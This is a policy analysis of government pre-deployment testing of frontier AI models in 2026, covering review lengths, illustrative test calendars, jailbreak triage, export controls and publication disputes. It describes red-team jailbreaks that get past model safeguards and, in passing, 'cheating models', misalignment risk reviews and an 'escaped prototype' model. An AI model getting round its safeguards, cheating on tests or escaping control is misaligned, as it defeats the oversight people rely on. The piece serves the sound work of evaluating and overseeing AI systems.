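The draft order that President Trump was due to sign on May 21 would have given the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 90 days. Some AI companies wanted 14 days, according to CNN reporting cited in ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. Trump called off the signing after an overnight pressure campaign by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, David Sacks and others, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)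 quotes Politico calling the change the industry's "latest victory". Sean Cooksey of the lobbying firm BGR called it only a "minor win", because the rest of the order was practically the same.

Under the White House order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners, such as banks and utilities. The public gets it later, and the order sets no limit on how long the trusted partners' stage can last. Press accounts often mistakenly describe the 30 days as a period before public release, including Fortune (2026) and O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

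On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the government had approved, at the administration's request. It began the public release on July 9, after the administration agreed, according to Quartz (2026). If officials had first used their full 30 days and the limited release had then lasted the same 13 days, the public would have waited 43 days.

Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply with the order. The unpublished August framework may set a minimum.

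### The case for each side

Companies usually argue for short testing periods on commercial grounds. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wanted reviews to take "a few days or a few weeks" (Carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*). OpenAI wrote that the kind of government access it accepted for GPT-5.6 should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users.

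A better argument is that a long review delays defenders, because hospitals and banks cannot use a new model to find holes in their own systems until the government's period ends. If open-weight models trail frontier models by four to seven months on cyber skills, as UK AISI estimated, a 90-day review would use up 43% to 75% of that lead before any outside defender had the model. A 30-day review would use up 14% to 25%. The scheme is also voluntary, and a developer that would lend a model for one month might refuse to lend it for three.

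The argument for a longer period is that thorough testing happens in stages, and UK AISI described three in 2024. Quick automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and a report. If the results are worrying, testers spend another one to two weeks on manual work. The most thorough tests, which include full expert red-teaming and sometimes trials with human volunteers, can take several more weeks. A model that needed all three stages would probably take more than a month to test. Fixing problems takes more time, since UK AISI found new universal jailbreaks in every round of its GPT-5.6 tests.

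Thirty days looks about right for the models that the order covers, because it concerns only cyber skills and software can run most cyber tests day and night. Tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons depend more on recruiting people, so the case for 90 days would be much stronger for them.

### How long recent tests took

Published durations combine the time testers spend running or attacking a model with the time they spend negotiating, waiting for a repair or writing up results. UK AISI published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). But the institute may have had the model before the announcement, so the test could have taken longer than six days.

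The two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 has a clearer starting point. According to CAISI (2026), Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and the institutes published their results on July 23. That was four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* gives working time alone, dating UK AISI's 122 hacking runs with internet access to July 25–28.

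| Test | Working time | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, UK AISI jailbreak | 6 hours of expert work | Not published |
| Fable 5, UK AISI jailbreak | A few hours, then about 2 days | Unfinished at launch |
| Fable 5, US review of the repair | Not published | 18 days under export controls |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, US review | Not published | 13 days from limited to public release |
| Kimi K3, joint US and UK test | Not published | 7 days from release to results |
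| Seven models with internet access, UK AISI | 122 runs in 4 days | Not published |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, UK AISI | 15.4 hours for a median run | Not published |

The 18 days are a poor measure of how long testing takes, because much of that time was spent negotiating and building a new classifier. The same is probably true of GPT-5.6's 13 days, when officials were also deciding who should have the model. Where working time is known, it ranges from hours to a few days, so a government that needs a month is probably spending much of it on something other than testing.

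Usage limits can turn short tests into long ones. GPT-6 Astra's eleven runs on Zero Energy took a median of 42.6 hours each, so they would take about 20 days one after another but only a few days side by side. Outside testers often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage cap, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Some said they now get days with a model, down from weeks. Raising the cap might help them as much as extending the deadline.

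### An illustrative 30-day calendar

This calendar is an illustration, not an official plan. It assumes a test of cyber skills and safeguards in which the agency has its agreement, tasks and comparison scores ready before the first day.

| Days | Work | What officials learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Connect the model and reproduce some of the developer's scores | Whether the set-up works |
| 3–7 | Run the automated tests and start attacking the safeguards | Which skills exceed those of released models |
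| 8–17 | Run long simulated attacks, bring in expert red-teamers and read the records of runs | How far an attack gets, and how long a jailbreak takes |
| 18–23 | Attack the repaired, near-final version | Whether the repairs stop known attacks and close variations |
| 24–27 | Recheck surprising results and get comments from other agencies | Which findings hold up |
| 28–30 | Brief officials and the developer, with time in reserve for faults | What testers found and what they did not test |

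Testers should report each jailbreak to the developer on the day they find it. If they saved them all for day 17, the developer would have almost no time to fix them. Testers have only about 21 working days, although the computers can keep running at weekends.

Unlike a 90-day test, this calendar has no trials comparing volunteers who use the model with others who don't, and no time to build a new simulated network if the model solves all the existing ones. Officials could not determine how much the model helps a beginner, or whether its safeguards would withstand a team that spent months attacking them. If the developer changed the model after day 17, the capability scores would come from a slightly different version than the one users get.

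With 14 days, testers could keep the automated tests and about a week of manual work, but would probably have to drop the second attack on the safeguards. They could report that the first version had a weakness, but not whether the released version still had it. UK AISI was in this position when GPT-5.5 launched.

A week of testing was enough to show that Kimi K3 was well behind the most capable American models, though it would not have been enough to separate two models of similar ability. The institutes ran 41 exploit-writing tasks and ten attacks on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. In the exploit tasks, it never gained full control of a target, whereas those models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. The institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Moonshot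 hosted the model. They estimated its overall cyber ability from the exploit tasks alone, so that estimate was less certain than those for other models.

### An illustrative 72-hour test of a reported jailbreak

The next timetable is also an illustration. It compresses the process that CNAS recommends for reported jailbreaks into three days, which requires enough staff to work in shifts around the clock.

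| Hours | Work |
|---|---|
| 0–6 | Record the prompts, model version and failed attempts, and ask the developer to preserve that version and its logs |
| 6–18 | Repeat the attack at least 30 times and run any exploit it produces |
| 18–42 | Try new wordings and harder targets, and give the same tasks to the unprotected model and to rival models |
| 42–60 | Attack the developer's temporary repair, if it has one |
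| 60–72 | Check the records, agree a range for severity and brief officials |

Testers who make 30 attempts would usually find a technique that works one time in 10, but would miss one that works one time in 50 more than half the time. Long attacks barely fit the schedule, because testers would have to start a 42-hour run by hour 18 to finish it by hour 60, and they could not repeat it if something broke.

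This timetable covers only the field in the report and includes no search for unrelated jailbreaks. Testers would have to rely on older capability scores for the underlying model and would have little time to measure how many harmless requests the repair blocks. By the end, they could tell officials whether the jailbreak is real, what it produced, and whether rival models did the same on the tasks tested. They could not say that the safeguards as a whole are sound, that nobody could get something worse with the same technique, or that the repair would stop an attacker who adapts.

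Even a three-day test would have taken much longer than officials did in June. If a 72-hour test had started when Amazon shared its report, it would have ended on Sunday night, two days after Lutnick's letter. Testing the harder targets, scheduled here for hours 18 to 42, would have filled the main gap in the evidence about the bypass.

A developer may not have a repair ready by hour 42. In 2025 OpenAI took at most one business day to fix two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. But the attacks that exploited them relied partly on ordinary software flaws, which are often quicker to repair than a classifier that has to learn a new way to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

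### Ways to save time

**Preparing the tests in advance** is the best way to save time, because it also makes the results more reliable. UK AISI reviews and approves its experiments and a draft report before it starts testing a model. Testers then have less to do under pressure, and they can't quietly change what counts as a worrying score after seeing the result. However, tests become less useful with reuse, and replacing them is expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a single unpublished software flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. A new test with twenty of these flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, or 10% to 20% of CAISI's annual budget.

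Software can also stop a test once more runs would add little. A free tool described in UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* cut planned runs by 57% to 97% in trials without affecting the score estimates. But those trials used public question sets and writing tasks, not simulated cyberattacks, where a single rare success may be the most important result. A model that succeeds in 3% of attempts has about a 54% chance of failing 20 in a row, so a tester who stopped after 20 failures would probably miss the danger. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate falls below 1%. For the most dangerous tasks, it would be safer to complete all planned runs.

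**Signing agreements in advance**, as CAISI has done, leaves lawyers less to settle when a model arrives and barely affects reliability. It does reduce independence somewhat, because testers who want access next time have a reason to avoid annoying the company. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that outside evaluators "have to stay on their good side". Governments face less of this pressure because they have other powers over developers.

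The main drawback of **keeping cleared specialists on call** is the expense, because the agency has to pay them between tests. The same few people also judge every model and may repeat the same mistakes. An agency could reduce this risk by replacing one or two of them for each test.

**Testing an earlier version** could let testers do much of the work before the 30 days begin. UK AISI considered doing most of its testing on "proxy" models, which are similar to the final model but available sooner. It regards how to define "similar" as an open question. Capability scores probably carry over better than safeguard results, because developers can change a classifier in the last week. Testers could rerun a sample of the capability tasks on the final model and start again if the scores changed much.

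Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues for testing models during training because a misaligned model could do harm before it is released. OpenAI's escaped prototype supports his point, but government testers would need access much earlier than most companies now give it.

**Sharing the work between the United States and Britain** saves the most time if one institute tests biology and the other tests hacking. But then neither checks the other's results. If only one of them had tested o1 in 2024, nobody would have noticed how much its ranking depended on the choice of hacking tasks.

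Politics also limits sharing. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. UK AISI had already not received Mythos 5.1 before its release that month, but it tested GPT-6 Astra early and later got a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. If UK AISI has to wait for the American agencies to finish, either testing takes longer than if both countries tested at the same time, or the British tests happen after launch.

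**Checking a sample of the developer's own results** saves a lot of work but reduces independence the most. Suppose a company reports 200 task results, 10 of which are wrong, and officials rerun a random sample. A sample of 20 has a 66% chance of including at least one wrong result, and a sample of 50 has a 95% chance. Officials would still have to tell an error from ordinary variation between runs.

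Sampling catches false results but misses tests that the company never ran or ran with too little effort. Officials could use sampling for skills where the model seems far from dangerous, and run their own tests where the company's scores are close to a threshold.

### Too few testers

Even with these methods, one agency can test only so many models at once. Jessica Ji of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told CNN that CAISI lacks the staff and computing power of the big technology companies (Gold, 2026, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*). On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Liu estimated that testing one model at a federally funded research centre would take a dozen people for a month. At that rate, testing all three models at once would take 36 people for a month.

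Jailbreak reports are harder to plan for, and no agency could give each one a 72-hour test. Testers could instead spend a few hours sorting them, running the reported prompts on several models at once and passing a case to the developer if weaker public models give the same answers. They should try at least one hard target before passing a case on. They could also fully test a random sample of the cases they passed on to find out how often the quick check was wrong.

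An emergency also takes people away from planned tests. If CAISI moved its hacking specialists to work on a reported jailbreak for three days, they would lose a tenth of the 30 days they had to test their current model. The White House order does not provide for pausing the 30-day period, so it would help if officials and developers agreed in advance whether those days count.

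## From test results to a decision and a public report

When the testers finish, someone else has to decide what happens to the model. Testers can report that a jailbreak works in 3 of 10 attempts and produces working code for breaking into a computer. Whether that justifies withdrawing the model also depends on what its users would lose, what attackers can already get elsewhere and how much risk officials will accept. Testers are no better qualified than anyone else to decide how much risk is acceptable.

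Separating testing from decision-making also protects the evidence, because an agency that has publicly restricted a product will find it awkward to report a month later that its own test was faulty. UK AISI leaves release decisions to developers, and CNAS says its proposed process for jailbreak reports would inform the government's decisions without making them. In the United States it is less clear who decides. The NSA Director can label a model under Executive Order 14409, but the developer still chooses whether to release it. In June, however, the Commerce Secretary made the decision under a 2018 export law.

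### Why the same result can lead to opposite decisions

Suppose officials think there is a probability *p* that a jailbreak is truly dangerous. If it is, leaving the model online for another day does harm *H*. Switching the model off for a day costs its users and developer *C*. Switching it off is worthwhile if

p × H > C, or p > C / H

If a day of dangerous access would do 20 times as much harm as a day without the model, officials should act once they think the chance of danger is above 5%. If it would do only three times as much, they should wait until the chance is above 33%. Two officials who read the same test report and agree on a 10% chance could therefore reach opposite decisions.

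Nobody can measure *H* precisely, so the formula is mainly useful for showing where people disagree. In June, Anthropic argued that *p* was close to zero because weaker models could do the same things. Officials seem to have worried more about *H*, because the model behind Fable 5's safeguards was so capable. Test results change *p*, so a withdrawal based on thin evidence is easier to defend if officials promise to review it when the results arrive.

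### Matching the response to the severity

CNAS recommends responding more strongly and quickly when the risk is higher. For the model itself, it lists patching the jailbreak, correcting the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to people with verified identities, and cutting off public access. Officials could also record a minor finding and watch for changes, or let trusted partners keep using a model after public access ends. CNAS does not specify how severe a jailbreak must be for each response, so the pairings below are illustrative.

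| Response | Severity it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Note and monitor | The output adds nothing to what other tools provide | Someone must retest as techniques improve |
| Patch | A few prompts work, and the gain to an attacker is small | Some harmless requests get blocked |
| Stronger safeguards | The technique works across a whole field, or easily adapts to a patch | Weeks of work, and more harmless requests blocked |
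| Access by verified identity | The output is dangerous, but many honest users need the same skill | People who can't prove who they are lose access |
| Trusted partners only | The model could help with severe attacks, and identity checks would miss too many attackers | Most defenders lose access, and someone has to choose the partners |
| Withdrawal | Severe harm is likely soon, and nothing milder would work in time | Everyone loses access |

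The strongest responses are often the quickest to carry out. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours but needed more than two weeks to build a new classifier and satisfy officials. A severe jailbreak that is spreading fast may justify withdrawing a model for a few days, even if a patch will eventually be enough. Officials should name a test result that would allow the model back. Their reported demand in June, for guardrails that nobody could bypass, did not include one.

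A fix is less urgent when few people know the jailbreak. The developer can take a week over a good repair if only a government team knows it, but not if someone has posted the prompt online.

Verified access has to exist before an emergency. In June, Anthropic could not yet verify its users well enough, so officials had no working option between a patch and limiting access to a much smaller group of users. Identity checks also have limits, because an attacker can steal a verified account.

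CNAS also suggests a broader response of helping to harden the systems that attackers are likely to target. This would work even for open-weight models, which no developer can recall. It also wants CAISI and the NSA to meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead, so that officials would already know the state of the field when a crisis began.

On the public evidence, Amazon's bypass would score at or near the bottom of Anthropic's severity scale. That score suggests monitoring the problem, or patching it if officials wanted some protection against the harder targets that nobody had reported testing. The government instead brought about a full withdrawal.

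### Export controls as a response to a jailbreak

In his letter, Lutnick justified the controls by citing the risk of foreign military use, not the jailbreak. He relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert cited by The Straits Times said the Commerce Department had never used that power before.

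Whether the power covers Fable 5 depends on what counts as an export. A foreign customer sends text to a server, gets text back and never holds a copy of the model. Export-control experts said the regulations do not control such remote access. The government would have a stronger case if a company sent the model's weights abroad. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government rescinded in 2025, had controlled the weights of some models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Officials could argue that the model's answers export controlled know-how, but the department did not respond to questions about its authority. Anthropic complied within hours, so officials did not have to defend their reading of the law before the model went offline.

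Even if the order was lawful, it was a poor response to a jailbreak. It restricted access by nationality, but a jailbreak works equally well for everyone. Under the letter's terms, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while the security team at a British hospital lost access to the model. Controls like these make more sense against the diversion that Lutnick described. The order stopped the jailbreak only because Anthropic cut everyone off.

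Security professionals objected to the controls on practical grounds, and leaders at Nvidia and Adobe were among those who signed the open letter against them. Kelley (2026), in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model*, says the signatories were concerned about international competition and the need to patch vulnerabilities. Defenders had lost a tool, while attackers could still use rival models that found the same flaws.

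The two halves of this argument conflict. If rival models were just as good, defenders could have switched to them with little loss. If Fable 5 was much better, a way around its safeguards was also more worrying. The objection is stronger for Mythos 5, whose approved users were already using its full hacking capabilities to fix software. Officials seem to have accepted part of this objection, since they let Mythos 5 return first.

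According to CNAS, the administration replied that the report had come from a "highly credible trusted partner". A credible source is a good reason to take a report seriously, but it doesn't show how much the technique adds to what attackers can do. The stronger replies came from officials who said Mythos had set a bar other models did not reach, and from Jeffrey Kessler, who testified that the department had evaluated the risk. The government has not published that evaluation.

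### A voluntary scheme with a licence requirement beside it

Lutnick's letter required a licence ten days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models. The two are technically compatible because the disclaimer applies only to what the order creates, not to other laws. Wilson Sonsini notes that it does not address export controls, and that a model with the covered label would be a strong candidate for them. A developer that volunteers a model for labelling might therefore help the government build a case for restricting it.

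The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the August framework is voluntary only in name. Protect Democracy, which is suing for the framework's text, complains that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products and which customers get them. The limited first release of GPT-5.6 Sol and Lutnick's use of the word "approve" for Fable 5 lend these claims some support.

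But a developer can still legally release a model without asking, and the companies at the August meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Some may simply want early warning of official objections. "De facto licensing" describes the pressure on developers better than it describes the law. In one respect the present system is worse for developers than licensing, which would normally come with published criteria, a deadline and a way to appeal. Wilson Sonsini points out that the order sets no deadline for the government to respond and gives developers little ability to challenge a label.

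Before the August meeting, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wrote that companies need "clear rules, not constantly changing dictates", as Fortune (2026) reports. Senate Democrats blamed the uncertainty for American businesses' move to cheaper Chinese AI. The lower price is probably a bigger reason, though the sudden loss of Fable 5 probably also worried companies that had built products on it.

### What a rapid report should contain

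An official who receives a report on the last day of a test may read only the first page and repeat one sentence of it in public. The first page should therefore state the test's limits as well as its main finding. Six items cover most of what a reader needs.

| Item | What to include | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version tested | Model and safeguard versions, with dates and later changes | OpenAI changed GPT-5.5's safeguards after UK AISI had jailbroken them |
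| Access given | Which safeguards were off, what testers could see, usage limits | UK AISI saw each classifier's verdict on GPT-5.6 |
| Time spent | Hours of expert work, separate from calendar days | UK AISI needed six hours to jailbreak GPT-5.5 |
| Results | Successes, attempts and scores of comparison models | Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Confidence | The range of plausible success rates, and possible faults in the set-up | Three successes in ten fit any true rate from about 7% to 65% |
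| Not tested | Skills, targets and attacks that testers had no time for | The public evidence has no test of Amazon's bypass on hard, unknown flaws |

The wording of the conclusion also matters. An official who reads "The jailbreak is minor" may stop worrying. A more useful version, invented here as an example, would be: "In 30 attempts on known flaws, the jailbreak produced nothing that two rival models could not. We did not try it on unknown flaws." This is still short, and the official can see from it which test to ask for next.

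Testers should also record who could change the report. A developer may ask them to remove trade secrets, and an intelligence agency may remove the description of a method. Both changes can be reasonable, but readers need to know whether they affected the conclusions.

### How METR reports the limits of its evidence

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, set a good example in October by opening a review with its limitations. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they might act on goals their developer did not intend. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called the review "relatively lightweight". The reviewers did not have the deeper access that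 Anthropic later gave METR.

The opening also discloses that Anthropic could have redacted the review or stopped its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR made small changes to wording, clarity and method without altering its conclusions. Even with this disclosure, a reader of a published review can't know whether a developer with a veto has blocked another one.

METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. It was less impressed by the safeguards and alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also wrote that examples missing from the public version had made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can't check those examples,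 but they at least know the examples were unfavorable.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a limitations section, which covers the possibility that its models have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes. Reviewers can start with the weaknesses a developer lists, but the developer chooses what to list.

METR has other, smaller reporting habits worth copying. In its review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) specified that it had assessed the February 11 draft, explained how its view of a March 3 draft differed, and promised an update if changes in the public version affected its opinion. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives the four-week period its assessment covers. Such dates are particularly useful in rapid testing, where the developer may change the safeguards on the day the report is published.

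Since October METR has had better terms from Anthropic. Six of its staff received company hardware, office space and access close to that of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions of material such as customer data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive private data. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research, a finding that a simple pass or fail would have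 left out.

METR reviewed company documents over a longer period, so not all of its methods will transfer to a three-day test, but its disclosures would transfer easily. CAISI could add a sentence to each public report stating whether its conclusions relied on classified evidence and whether the White House or the developer had asked for changes.

### The dispute over publication

CAISI would first have to resume publishing reports. By August, only weeks after its results on Kimi K3 came out, members of Congress were asking why it had stopped, according to ABC News. In November the White House still did not answer specific questions about the center, and pointed instead to the new Super Intelligence Force and a report on AI risks that the president had commissioned from his science advisers.

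CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that under the August framework, neither the government nor a developer has to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to mention it, calling the process "productive". A company whose review went badly would have less reason to mention it.

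More than two dozen organisations from the left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Semafor. In their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they warn that governing an important technology without accountability would probably reduce public trust. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who usually writes about competition with China, objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Forlini reports.

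Secrecy also makes it harder for the government to defend its decisions. Homeland Security News Wire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* points out that people can suspect favouritism when officials clear a model and a grudge when they block one, as with Fable 5. Without published criteria, honest officials cannot prove either suspicion wrong.

The case for secrecy is strongest for test questions and jailbreaks that the developer has not yet fixed. Publishing a precise threshold could let a developer tune a model to score just below it. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, an opinion piece, adds that early access could give the government an advantage in cyberattack and defence, which it would want to keep private. The writer also doubts that officials are hiding a finished method, because the science is still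 immature.

If the science is immature, that is a reason to publish more. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field cannot develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, which researchers have no settled way to measure. Cyber tests are more developed, but they still have problems with weak set-ups and cheating models, which outside readers can help find.

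The government has claimed secrecy for much more than test questions. In September, TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* quoted a White House spokesperson saying that officials would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material "to everyone". By October 30 the government was arguing that disclosing the 60 pages of withheld records could cause "grave damage to national security", according to Bot Mutiny. The only record it cited on its legal authority is a draft of the executive order dated May 24, which it withheld as privileged advice. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse run with AI developers, but the government's index lists no record under that description.

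The claim may be partly justified, since the seven-page framework could contain details of the classified test. But a definition of "covered model" or a list of participating companies would not help anyone write an exploit. Homeland Security News Wire suggests withholding the sensitive details and publishing the definitions and criteria. Officials could also publish test scores, and withhold the description of a weakness until the developer has fixed it.

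ABC News compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars and publishes the results. The comparison is imperfect because a hacking-test score, unlike a crash-test score, might help criminals choose which model to try first, although they can learn much the same from developers' announcements. The greater risk may be that publication discourages companies from volunteering their models, though OpenAI, at least, has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

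Britain provides the best evidence that agencies can publish safely. UK AISI's December report on GPT-6.2 Astra disclosed the number of runs, the cost and the setup error, even though the model had just taken over a hardened network. American officials would need a specific reason to think similar reports from CAISI would be more dangerous, and they have not given one publicly.

As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims. Congress may get the documents before the public does, because committees in the incoming Democratic House can subpoena them.
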